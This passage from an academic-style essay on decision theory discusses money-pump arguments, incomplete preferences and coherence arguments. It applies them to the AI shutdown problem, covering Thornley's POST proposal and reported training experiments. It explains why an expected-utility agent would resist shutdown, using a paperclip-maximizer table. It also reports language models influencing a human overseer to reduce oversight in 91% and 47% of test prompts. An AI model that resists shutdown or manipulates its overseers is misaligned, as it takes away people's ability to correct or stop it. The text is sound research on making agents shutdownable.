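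This answer works when the agent already holds law, but not in the contract example, where the agent is planning for two possible starts. Refusing both offers has lower expected utility under both utility functions, so an agent that compares whole plans by expected utility will reject that plan. Yet the contract is also a case of opaque sweetening, because whichever career the agent starts with, it has a preferential gap between what it gets with the contract and what it gets without it. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer the contract, while Statewise Maximality permits the agent to refuse it. Whether the agent loses anything by not signing therefore depends on which of these principles is true.

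### Resolute choice and sunk costs

Under Thornley's and Petersen's rules, as under Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990), what an agent chooses can depend on options that are no longer available. A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start and then carries it out, in some versions of the theory even when it would prefer to deviate. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls the psychological feasibility of this a fundamental problem. The paper treats the agent at each point as a separate self, and these selves may have to cooperate to carry out a plan. The problem is less serious for an agent that only has to settle preferential gaps, because its later selves give up nothing by cooperating.

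In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this milder kind of resoluteness the Conservative Approach, which he takes from Rabinowicz. On this approach, an agent follows the plan it has adopted unless it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson accepts that this would block his argument for Completeness if rationality required it, but he doesn't think rationality does. Suppose the agent planned to keep law throughout the four-offer pump and is now considering the last offer, music⁻. It had presumably rejected the plan of taking music⁻ only because it could have had music instead. Music is no longer available, so that reason no longer applies, and it is hard to see why taking music⁻ would be irrational.

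Mark Machina argued that past possibilities can matter. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. If the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother then prefers to give the treat to Abigail, though she had no such preference before. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. He doesn't think an agent can similarly treat "law⁻ when I could have had law" as a different outcome from law⁻, because it would be irrational to care about the lost opportunity for its own sake.

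An agent with gaps doesn't have to value this policy for its own sake. It needs some way to choose between music and law⁻, and a habit of never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down will do at least as well as tossing a coin. Gustafsson says that the Conservative Approach conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if the approach is meant as a requirement of rationality, so his objection doesn't show that an agent with gaps will lose anything. But if he is right, the agent can't appeal to its habit to show that giving up law was rational, because his precaution principle applies even to an agent that is certain it will choose well later.

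In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley is more favourable to incomplete preferences, arguing that an agent can have them and still be rational over a sequence of choices. He starts from a puzzle about choosing between two incomparable holidays, scuba diving and a safari. His solution suggests that the relationship between what an agent prefers and what it may rationally choose is subtler than people usually assume.

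### Trammelling

A policy that prevents losses might also remove the gaps in an agent's preferences in practice, because after enough choices the agent might behave just like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He and Thornley are interested in gaps partly because of the problem of designing AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Thornley's proposal relies on a system having no preference between being shut down at one time and at another, so that it has no reason to interfere with its off switch. The proposal would fail if the system's choice policy filled these gaps.

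Petersen's answer uses Bradley's distinction between the choices that an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory and those the agent actually makes. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water that is equally far away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But its preferences permitted either choice at the start, so walking towards the hay doesn't show that it prefers hay.

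Wentworth objects that this only moves the trammelling to the start. The agent picks a plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If we are worried about shutdown, the agent's behavior matters, not what else it could have chosen at the outset. Petersen replies that the initial options matter because they show which outcomes the agent doesn't mind exchanging for one another. If several options remain permissible after one of them is sweetened, the agent still has a preferential gap.

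The contract example supports both of them. The agent has four plans, since it can accept or refuse each of the two offers. It rejects the plan of refusing both. Each of the other three fits a weighted average of the two scores:

| If it starts with law | If it starts with music | Weight on the first score |
|---|---|---|
| keeps law | takes law⁺ | 0.5 or more |
| takes music | takes law⁺ | 0.475 to 0.5 |
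| takes music | keeps music | 0.475 or less |

More generally, if an agent has finitely many plans and can randomize among them, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted average of the scores. An agent that settled on one plan for its whole life would therefore act like an expected utility maximizer, as Wentworth suspects. But its preferences don't determine the weights, so another agent with the same preferences could choose a plan that fits different weights.

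Petersen also considers agents that don't foresee all their choices. An unforeseen choice can cause trammelling only if it introduces new outcomes. For example, an agent that has given up law for music and then unexpectedly gets an offer of law⁻ has to refuse it, despite having a preferential gap between law⁻ and music.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect. If the options are divided into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, its choice always remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. If the only options are law, music and slightly soured versions of each, there are two classes, and the agent can still choose either law or music.

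But these classes exist only if comparability is transitive, and mild gaps rule that out, so the limit doesn't apply to mildly incomplete preferences in general. Petersen also shows, assuming only that preference is transitive, that the choice remains arbitrary if the available options are all incomparable with one another and there is no option that the agent strictly prefers to any of them.

An agent might also change its preferences. An agent that prefers law to music has a reason to resist a change that would make it choose music. An agent with a preferential gap between the two has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference, because neither choice is worse by its current standards. Thornley regards this as a serious limitation of his proposal and is unsure whether it can be avoided.

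### What an observer could tell

No single choice can reveal a gap, because an agent with complete preferences could have taken the same undominated option. An observer who sees the agent choose from several menus can learn more. When offered law, law⁺ and music, the two-score agent sometimes takes law⁺ and sometimes music, but never law. This fits a complete ranking on which law⁺ and music are equally good. But an agent with that ranking would always take music⁺ when offered law⁺, music and music⁺, whereas the two-score agent sometimes takes law⁺.

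An agent's history also provides evidence about whether its preferences are complete. Under Thornley's policy, an agent that has given up law for music always refuses law⁻, but an agent that has music and never had the option of law may accept it. Complete preferences over the careers alone would not explain this difference. Mandler (2009) examines how rational trade can distinguish incompleteness from indifference.

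These tests don't work if the agent settles every gap with the same weighted average, or if the choices all belong to one plan that fits such an average. An observer could also preserve Completeness by counting "law⁻ after turning down law" as a separate outcome. With outcomes this fine-grained, a complete ranking can fit any record of choices, but it is little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

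## What coherence arguments show about expected utility

Many writers on AI safety have used the losses of incoherent agents to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Their argument, usually called the coherence argument, goes like this:

1. If an agent's preferences don't fit the expected value of any utility function, the agent is liable to choose dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
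2. Sufficiently capable AI agents won't choose dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI agents will act as if they maximize expected utility.

Proponents often add that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down. Grace (2021) defends a link between coherence and goals in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, against Rohin Shah's argument that there isn't one.

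Step 3 is trivial if outcomes are described so finely that any record of choices fits some utility function. It yields predictions only if outcomes are described more coarsely, for example as careers or sums of money. *Money-Pump Arguments* limits how finely outcomes can be described by treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them.

Thornley denies step 1. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he defines a coherence theorem as a theorem that states step 1, and argues that none of the theorems people cite to support that step states it.

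### The theorems cited for the first step

| Result | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Complete and transitive preferences over lotteries, Independence, Continuity | The expected value of some utility function represents the preferences |
| Savage | Complete and transitive preferences over acts, and further axioms | Some probabilities and utilities together represent the preferences |
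| Dutch books | An agent that bets at prices set by exact degrees of belief | If these beliefs violate the laws of probability, the agent will accept a sure loss |
| Complete class theorem | A single utility for each policy in each state of the world | Undominated policies maximize expected utility under some probabilities |

The first two results don't involve dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem concerns acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. It derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences over acts. Savage's first axiom includes completeness. Without completeness, an agent may have a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, as Bewley's agent does.

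Dutch books do involve losses, but the losses come from a problem with the person's beliefs. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, so they spend $1.20 to get back exactly $1. The two-score agent can have ordinary probabilities and still have a gap between law and music.

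The argument also assumes that the person has a single price for each ticket at which they would either buy or sell it, which is a kind of completeness about bets. Suppose instead that their probabilities of rain run from 0.3 to 0.6, and that they bet only when every one of these probabilities favours the bet. They will pay at most 30 cents for the rain ticket and 40 cents for the other, or 70 cents for the pair, which is certain to pay a dollar. They will ask at least $1.30 to sell both. Nobody can make them lose for certain, although they have no exact degree of belief.

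The complete class theorem comes closest to step 1. Suppose the scores of law, music and teaching are instead the utilities of three policies in two states of the world. The third policy, like teaching in the earlier example, never comes out highest, because no probabilities of the states give it the highest expected utility. A coin toss between the first two policies dominates it. In general, if there are finitely many states and policies and randomizing is allowed, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

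The theorem assumes Completeness, because it requires each policy to have a single utility in each state. If each outcome has two scores, then with two states each policy has four numbers instead of two. An undominated policy still maximizes some weighted sum of the four, but in its next decision problem the agent can choose a policy that fits different weights, so there may be no single utility function that describes both choices.

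An agent that follows Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down can't be led to a loss by swaps across its preferential gaps. The agent has to agree to each swap, and it will refuse the last one. Such swaps therefore don't provide a separate argument for Completeness.

### What the other pumps need from Completeness

Completeness is one of four axioms, but the case for the other three also depends on it, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume completeness when the violation is subtler than a cycle of strict preference. His pump against such cycles doesn't need completeness, since the agent strictly prefers what it chooses at every step.

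Suppose an agent prefers x to y and y to z, but doesn't prefer x to z. If its preferences are complete, it finds z at least as good as x. Let x⁻ be a slightly worse version of x. If the difference is small enough, the agent still prefers x⁻ to y, and it also prefers z to x⁻. This gives a strict cycle, x⁻ ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x⁻, which an exploiter can use. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between x and z, meaning it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent, it may have a gap between x⁻ and z too. In that case there is no cycle to exploit. This fits Gustafsson's conclusion in 2016 that the money-pump argument for Transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences.

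The money-pump argument for Independence also relies on Completeness. Suppose the agent prefers x to y, but doesn't prefer a coin toss between x and z to a toss between y and z. If its preferences are complete, the second toss is at least as good as the first, and slightly improving y makes it strictly better. A shortsighted agent will swap the first toss for the improved second one, and then pay to exchange y for x if y comes up. (Exploiting an agent with foresight requires a more elaborate pump.) If there is a gap between the two tosses, the agent's preferences don't require it to make the first swap. Gustafsson's argument for Continuity, as we saw, also uses Completeness to exclude gaps between an option and a mixture.

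Without Completeness, coherence arguments establish only a ban on strict cycles. If there are finitely many options, this ban guarantees a utility function that agrees with every strict preference, but that function may also rank options between which the agent has no preference. *There are no coherence theorems* traces the stronger claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, in which he claimed to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, Omohundro overlooked Completeness and so mistook a ban on cycles for Transitivity.

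### Rational agents and trained systems

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires the axioms. The coherence argument depends on the prediction that capable AI systems will satisfy them, and neither claim implies the other.

Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that even if resolute choice is irrational, an engineer only needs to know whether a system can stick to a plan, and it clearly can. Money pumps then give the system no reason to complete its preferences.

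A system could end up with complete preferences even if rationality doesn't require them. Developers often train agents in environments where the agent can always tell which state it is in. Thornley notes that such environments always have an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, so a fully trained agent may choose the same way every time. If we define preferences by choices, that agent has complete preferences. This seems to me a better reason to expect Completeness than the threat of money pumps, although it depends on how developers train the system.

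Thornley's 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* drew several objections. One commenter replied that the theorems are real and plainly relevant to whether agents are coherent, and that Completeness seems quite reasonable. The commenter also said Thornley should describe a realistic case in which a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system has incomplete preferences.

The first objection describes the theorems fairly. If "coherence theorem" means any result showing that agents who avoid a certain kind of mistake are consistent in a certain way, the complete class theorem qualifies. But step 1 is a more specific claim, and broadening the term doesn't prove it. The second objection is a judgment that many decision theorists don't share. The third is harder to answer because it concerns the systems that people will actually build. If every useful system turned out to have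 complete preferences, the prediction in step 3 might be roughly right even though the argument for it was bad.

### Using gaps to keep an agent from resisting shutdown

Thornley answers the third objection by proposing to build agents with gaps in their preferences on purpose. The proposal starts from the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

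In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a theorem from Thornley (2024). Under some fairly familiar conditions, including Transitivity and backward induction, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button is not pressed will try to stop the button from being pressed. An agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. An agent with complete preferences avoids both results only if it is exactly indifferent, and any improvement to one option, however small, ends that indifference.

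A preferential gap is more robust. A trajectory is a possible "life" of the agent, up to its shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition he calls POST, which means having preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. He takes an agent to prefer one option to another if it would always choose that option, and to lack a preference if it would choose randomly between them.

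No improvement to a trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a longer or shorter one, so these gaps in its preferences are not mild. Thornley calls such preferences globally incomplete. They resemble McCarthy and Mikkola's example of an agent that compares only points on the same horizontal line. If the agent can compare all trajectories of the same length, the trajectories also fall into the separate classes that Petersen's limit on trammelling requires.

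One might worry that an agent with these preferences would choose randomly between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it gives some probability to each possible length, so it chooses between lotteries rather than trajectories. He illustrates this with a misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips:

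| Choice | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown loses the agent one paperclip but makes a longer run much more likely. An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because it gets more paperclips by doing so, whether the run is short or long.

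This follows from POST, extended to lotteries, and the principle that an agent with no preference between some options prefers not to give something up to shift probability from one to another. For example, someone with no preference among the ice creams on a prize wheel wouldn't bribe the shop to bias the wheel. Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy this principle, partly because training would discourage giving things up for no benefit.

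Thornley's principle is more demanding than it looks when the lack of preference is a gap. Let X be a fair coin toss between law and music, which scores (0.5, 0.5). Let Y give a 0.9 chance of law⁻ and a 0.1 chance of music⁻, which are versions of the two careers that are 0.01 lower on both scores. Y scores (0.57, 0.41). The principle requires the agent to prefer X, since Y only makes both careers worse and shifts probability between them, and there is a gap between law and music. But Y is higher on the first score, so under the multi-utility rule there is also a gap between X and Y. If the agent did prefer X, Independence would require it to prefer music with 0.025 added to both scores to law, and it doesn't. So an agent that satisfies the principle and keeps these gaps must violate Independence as well as Completeness.

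The full proposal has the same feature. With further conditions, Thornley derives a rule he calls Neutrality+. For each option, the agent works out the expected utility given each possible length and adds these up, ignoring how likely each length is. It then chooses the option with the highest total. In the table, allowing shutdown totals 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting totals 0 + 2 = 2.

Suppose the agent will face this choice only if a coin lands heads. On tails it makes no paperclips and is equally likely to run for one step or two. Before the toss, the plan to allow shutdown on heads averages about 0.64 paperclips if the agent runs for one step and 0.5 if it runs for two, for a total of about 1.14. The plan to resist averages 0 if it runs for one step and about 1.29 if it runs for two, for a total of about 1.29. So the agent prefers the plan to resist, but once the coin has landed heads, it prefers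 to allow shutdown.

Whether the agent resists shutdown therefore depends on what kind of resoluteness it has. An agent that always carried out its earlier plans would resist. An agent following the milder policies of the last section, which apply only where its preferences have gaps, would act on its present preference and allow shutdown.

Thornley says that these agents' preferences are complete in deployment, because the lotteries they face all give some probability to the same trajectory lengths. The proposed agent therefore doesn't hesitate between incomparable options in use. The gaps in the agent's preferences between trajectories still matter because they shape its preferences between these lotteries. Such an agent could satisfy Completeness in every choice it faced and still not maximize expected utility.

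### Training agents to have gaps

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues including Thornley tested whether training can produce POST. Their simplest agents move around a small grid collecting coins before shutdown, and can press a button that delays it. An agent gets less reward for choosing a trajectory length it has often chosen before. With two lengths available and one typical setting, an agent that has chosen the short one twice gets 0.9 times the usual reward for choosing it again, and about 1.11 times for choosing the long one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to randomize between lengths and collect the most valuable coins it can at each.

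Cullen and colleagues scored neutrality by how evenly an agent randomized between lengths, with a maximum of 1 when there were two lengths. On 200 new grids, agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 and 0.77 under two standard training methods, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The new-reward agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the value available at their chosen length than the ordinary agents did. Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomizing helped prevent overfitting.

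They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. In 1,000 test prompts, it chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, with a neutrality score of 0.97. The ordinarily trained model always took the long option with the more valuable coin. The new model kept randomizing even though the values varied between prompts, as we would expect of an agent with a gap.

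In a further test, the models could influence a human overseer and so reduce oversight. The ordinary model did so in 91% of 100 prompts, and the new model in 47%. That is a large reduction, but an agent that never resists shutdown would have to do much better. Thornley predicts reliable behavior only when the agent is uncertain about how long it will run under each option. Cullen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether POST leads to Neutrality+ in such environments. So far, the experiments show that training can instil these gaps in simple settings, but not in the useful and powerful system that the critic asked for.

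Thorstad objects that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. The usefulness scores don't settle this because they measure performance relative to the length the agent chose. The language model got the maximum score when it took the less valuable coin after choosing the short option, though a user who wanted coins would have been worse off in 564 of the 1,000 cases. Thornley argues that agents satisfying Neutrality+ would be useful in the ordinary sense, because they would act like someone certain that they couldn't affect their chance of dying at each moment, but this claim also still needs testing.

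Thorstad also questions whether the problem is as hard as the theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something it finds on a walk to leaving it alone, but drops it when asked. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. Such an agent would need no gaps in its preferences, though developers would have to instil the preference for stopping reliably. Thornley proposes POST for cases where they fail.

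### What forced choices reveal about language models

If capable systems tend towards complete preferences, we might see this in existing models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated questions with the order reversed and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

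Mazeika and colleagues fitted these frequencies with a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. The further apart two averages are, relative to the variation, the more reliably a language model should choose the outcome with the higher average. Larger language models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. When three outcomes were sampled at a time, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes than smaller models' were. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

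These results are evidence that larger models' choices look more like those of an expected utility maximizer, at least among models available by early 2025. They are weaker evidence about gaps in models' preferences, because Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a proxy for completeness but gave models no way to answer that they preferred neither outcome. A model with a gap might choose randomly, which looks like near-indifference, or by some fixed habit, which looks like a preference. The results also do not show that models become coherent in order to avoid dominated strategies. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training data explains why larger models' utilities resemble one another, and similar data could also explain some of the consistency.

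Forced choices could reveal a gap if researchers added sweetenings. Suppose a model reliably chooses law⁺ over law and music⁺ over music, but chooses about evenly between either version of law and either version of music. No assignment of averages and variation fits all of these choices. The variation would have to be small for the model to choose each sweetened career reliably over the original, and large for it to choose about evenly between music and both versions of law. Intervals of utility couldn't represent the two-score agent for much the same reason. To find such a gap, researchers would have to look at how often the model chose each option. To measure accuracy, Mazeika and colleagues reduced these frequencies to which outcome the model chose more often, which hides the difference between a slight lean and a firm preference.

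*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses prompts that could be adapted for this. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown or human oversight, ranked from 0 to 10. Researchers could vary both the points and the length of the period to check whether mixed choices persist over a range of trade-offs or only near one trade-off. But the prompts also tell the model that its goal is to maximize points, so a model that always picks 3 may just be following instructions.

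### Incomplete preferences in people and strict priorities in machines

Developers often train language models on people's forced choices too. People must pick one of two answers and can't say that the answers are incomparable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable answers will look irrational to the system learning from them, because they may choose differently when shown the same pair again.

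This matters in their model of an AI assistant that can either act or defer to a human. If the human is fully rational, the assistant always remains under human supervision. If the human's rationality is limited, the assistant remains under supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what the human wants. An assistant that mistakes gaps in the human's preferences for errors could therefore have less reason to defer. Because the incomplete preferences are the human's, the result supports building systems that can represent gaps in other people's preferences, whether or not the systems' own preferences have gaps.

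Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up Continuity instead for the shutdown problem. They first derive a version of Thornley's result by assuming that the human's preferences about the shutdown instruction are independent of their preferences about the task. They then let the value of shutting down depend on what the human says, as Thorstad's dog responds to a request. They rank obedience to the instruction lexically above the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading shutdown.

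The word "requires" in their title is too strong for this part of the argument. If success at the task has a maximum value, a large enough finite penalty for evading shutdown ranks risk-free outcomes in the same order as lexical priority does. The two approaches differ when there is only a small chance of disobeying. With a finite penalty, the agent accepts a tiny chance of missing an instruction in order to do useful work. With lexical priority, it gives up any amount of useful work to make that chance slightly smaller, just as the survival-first agent gives up any sum of money for a slightly better chance of survival.
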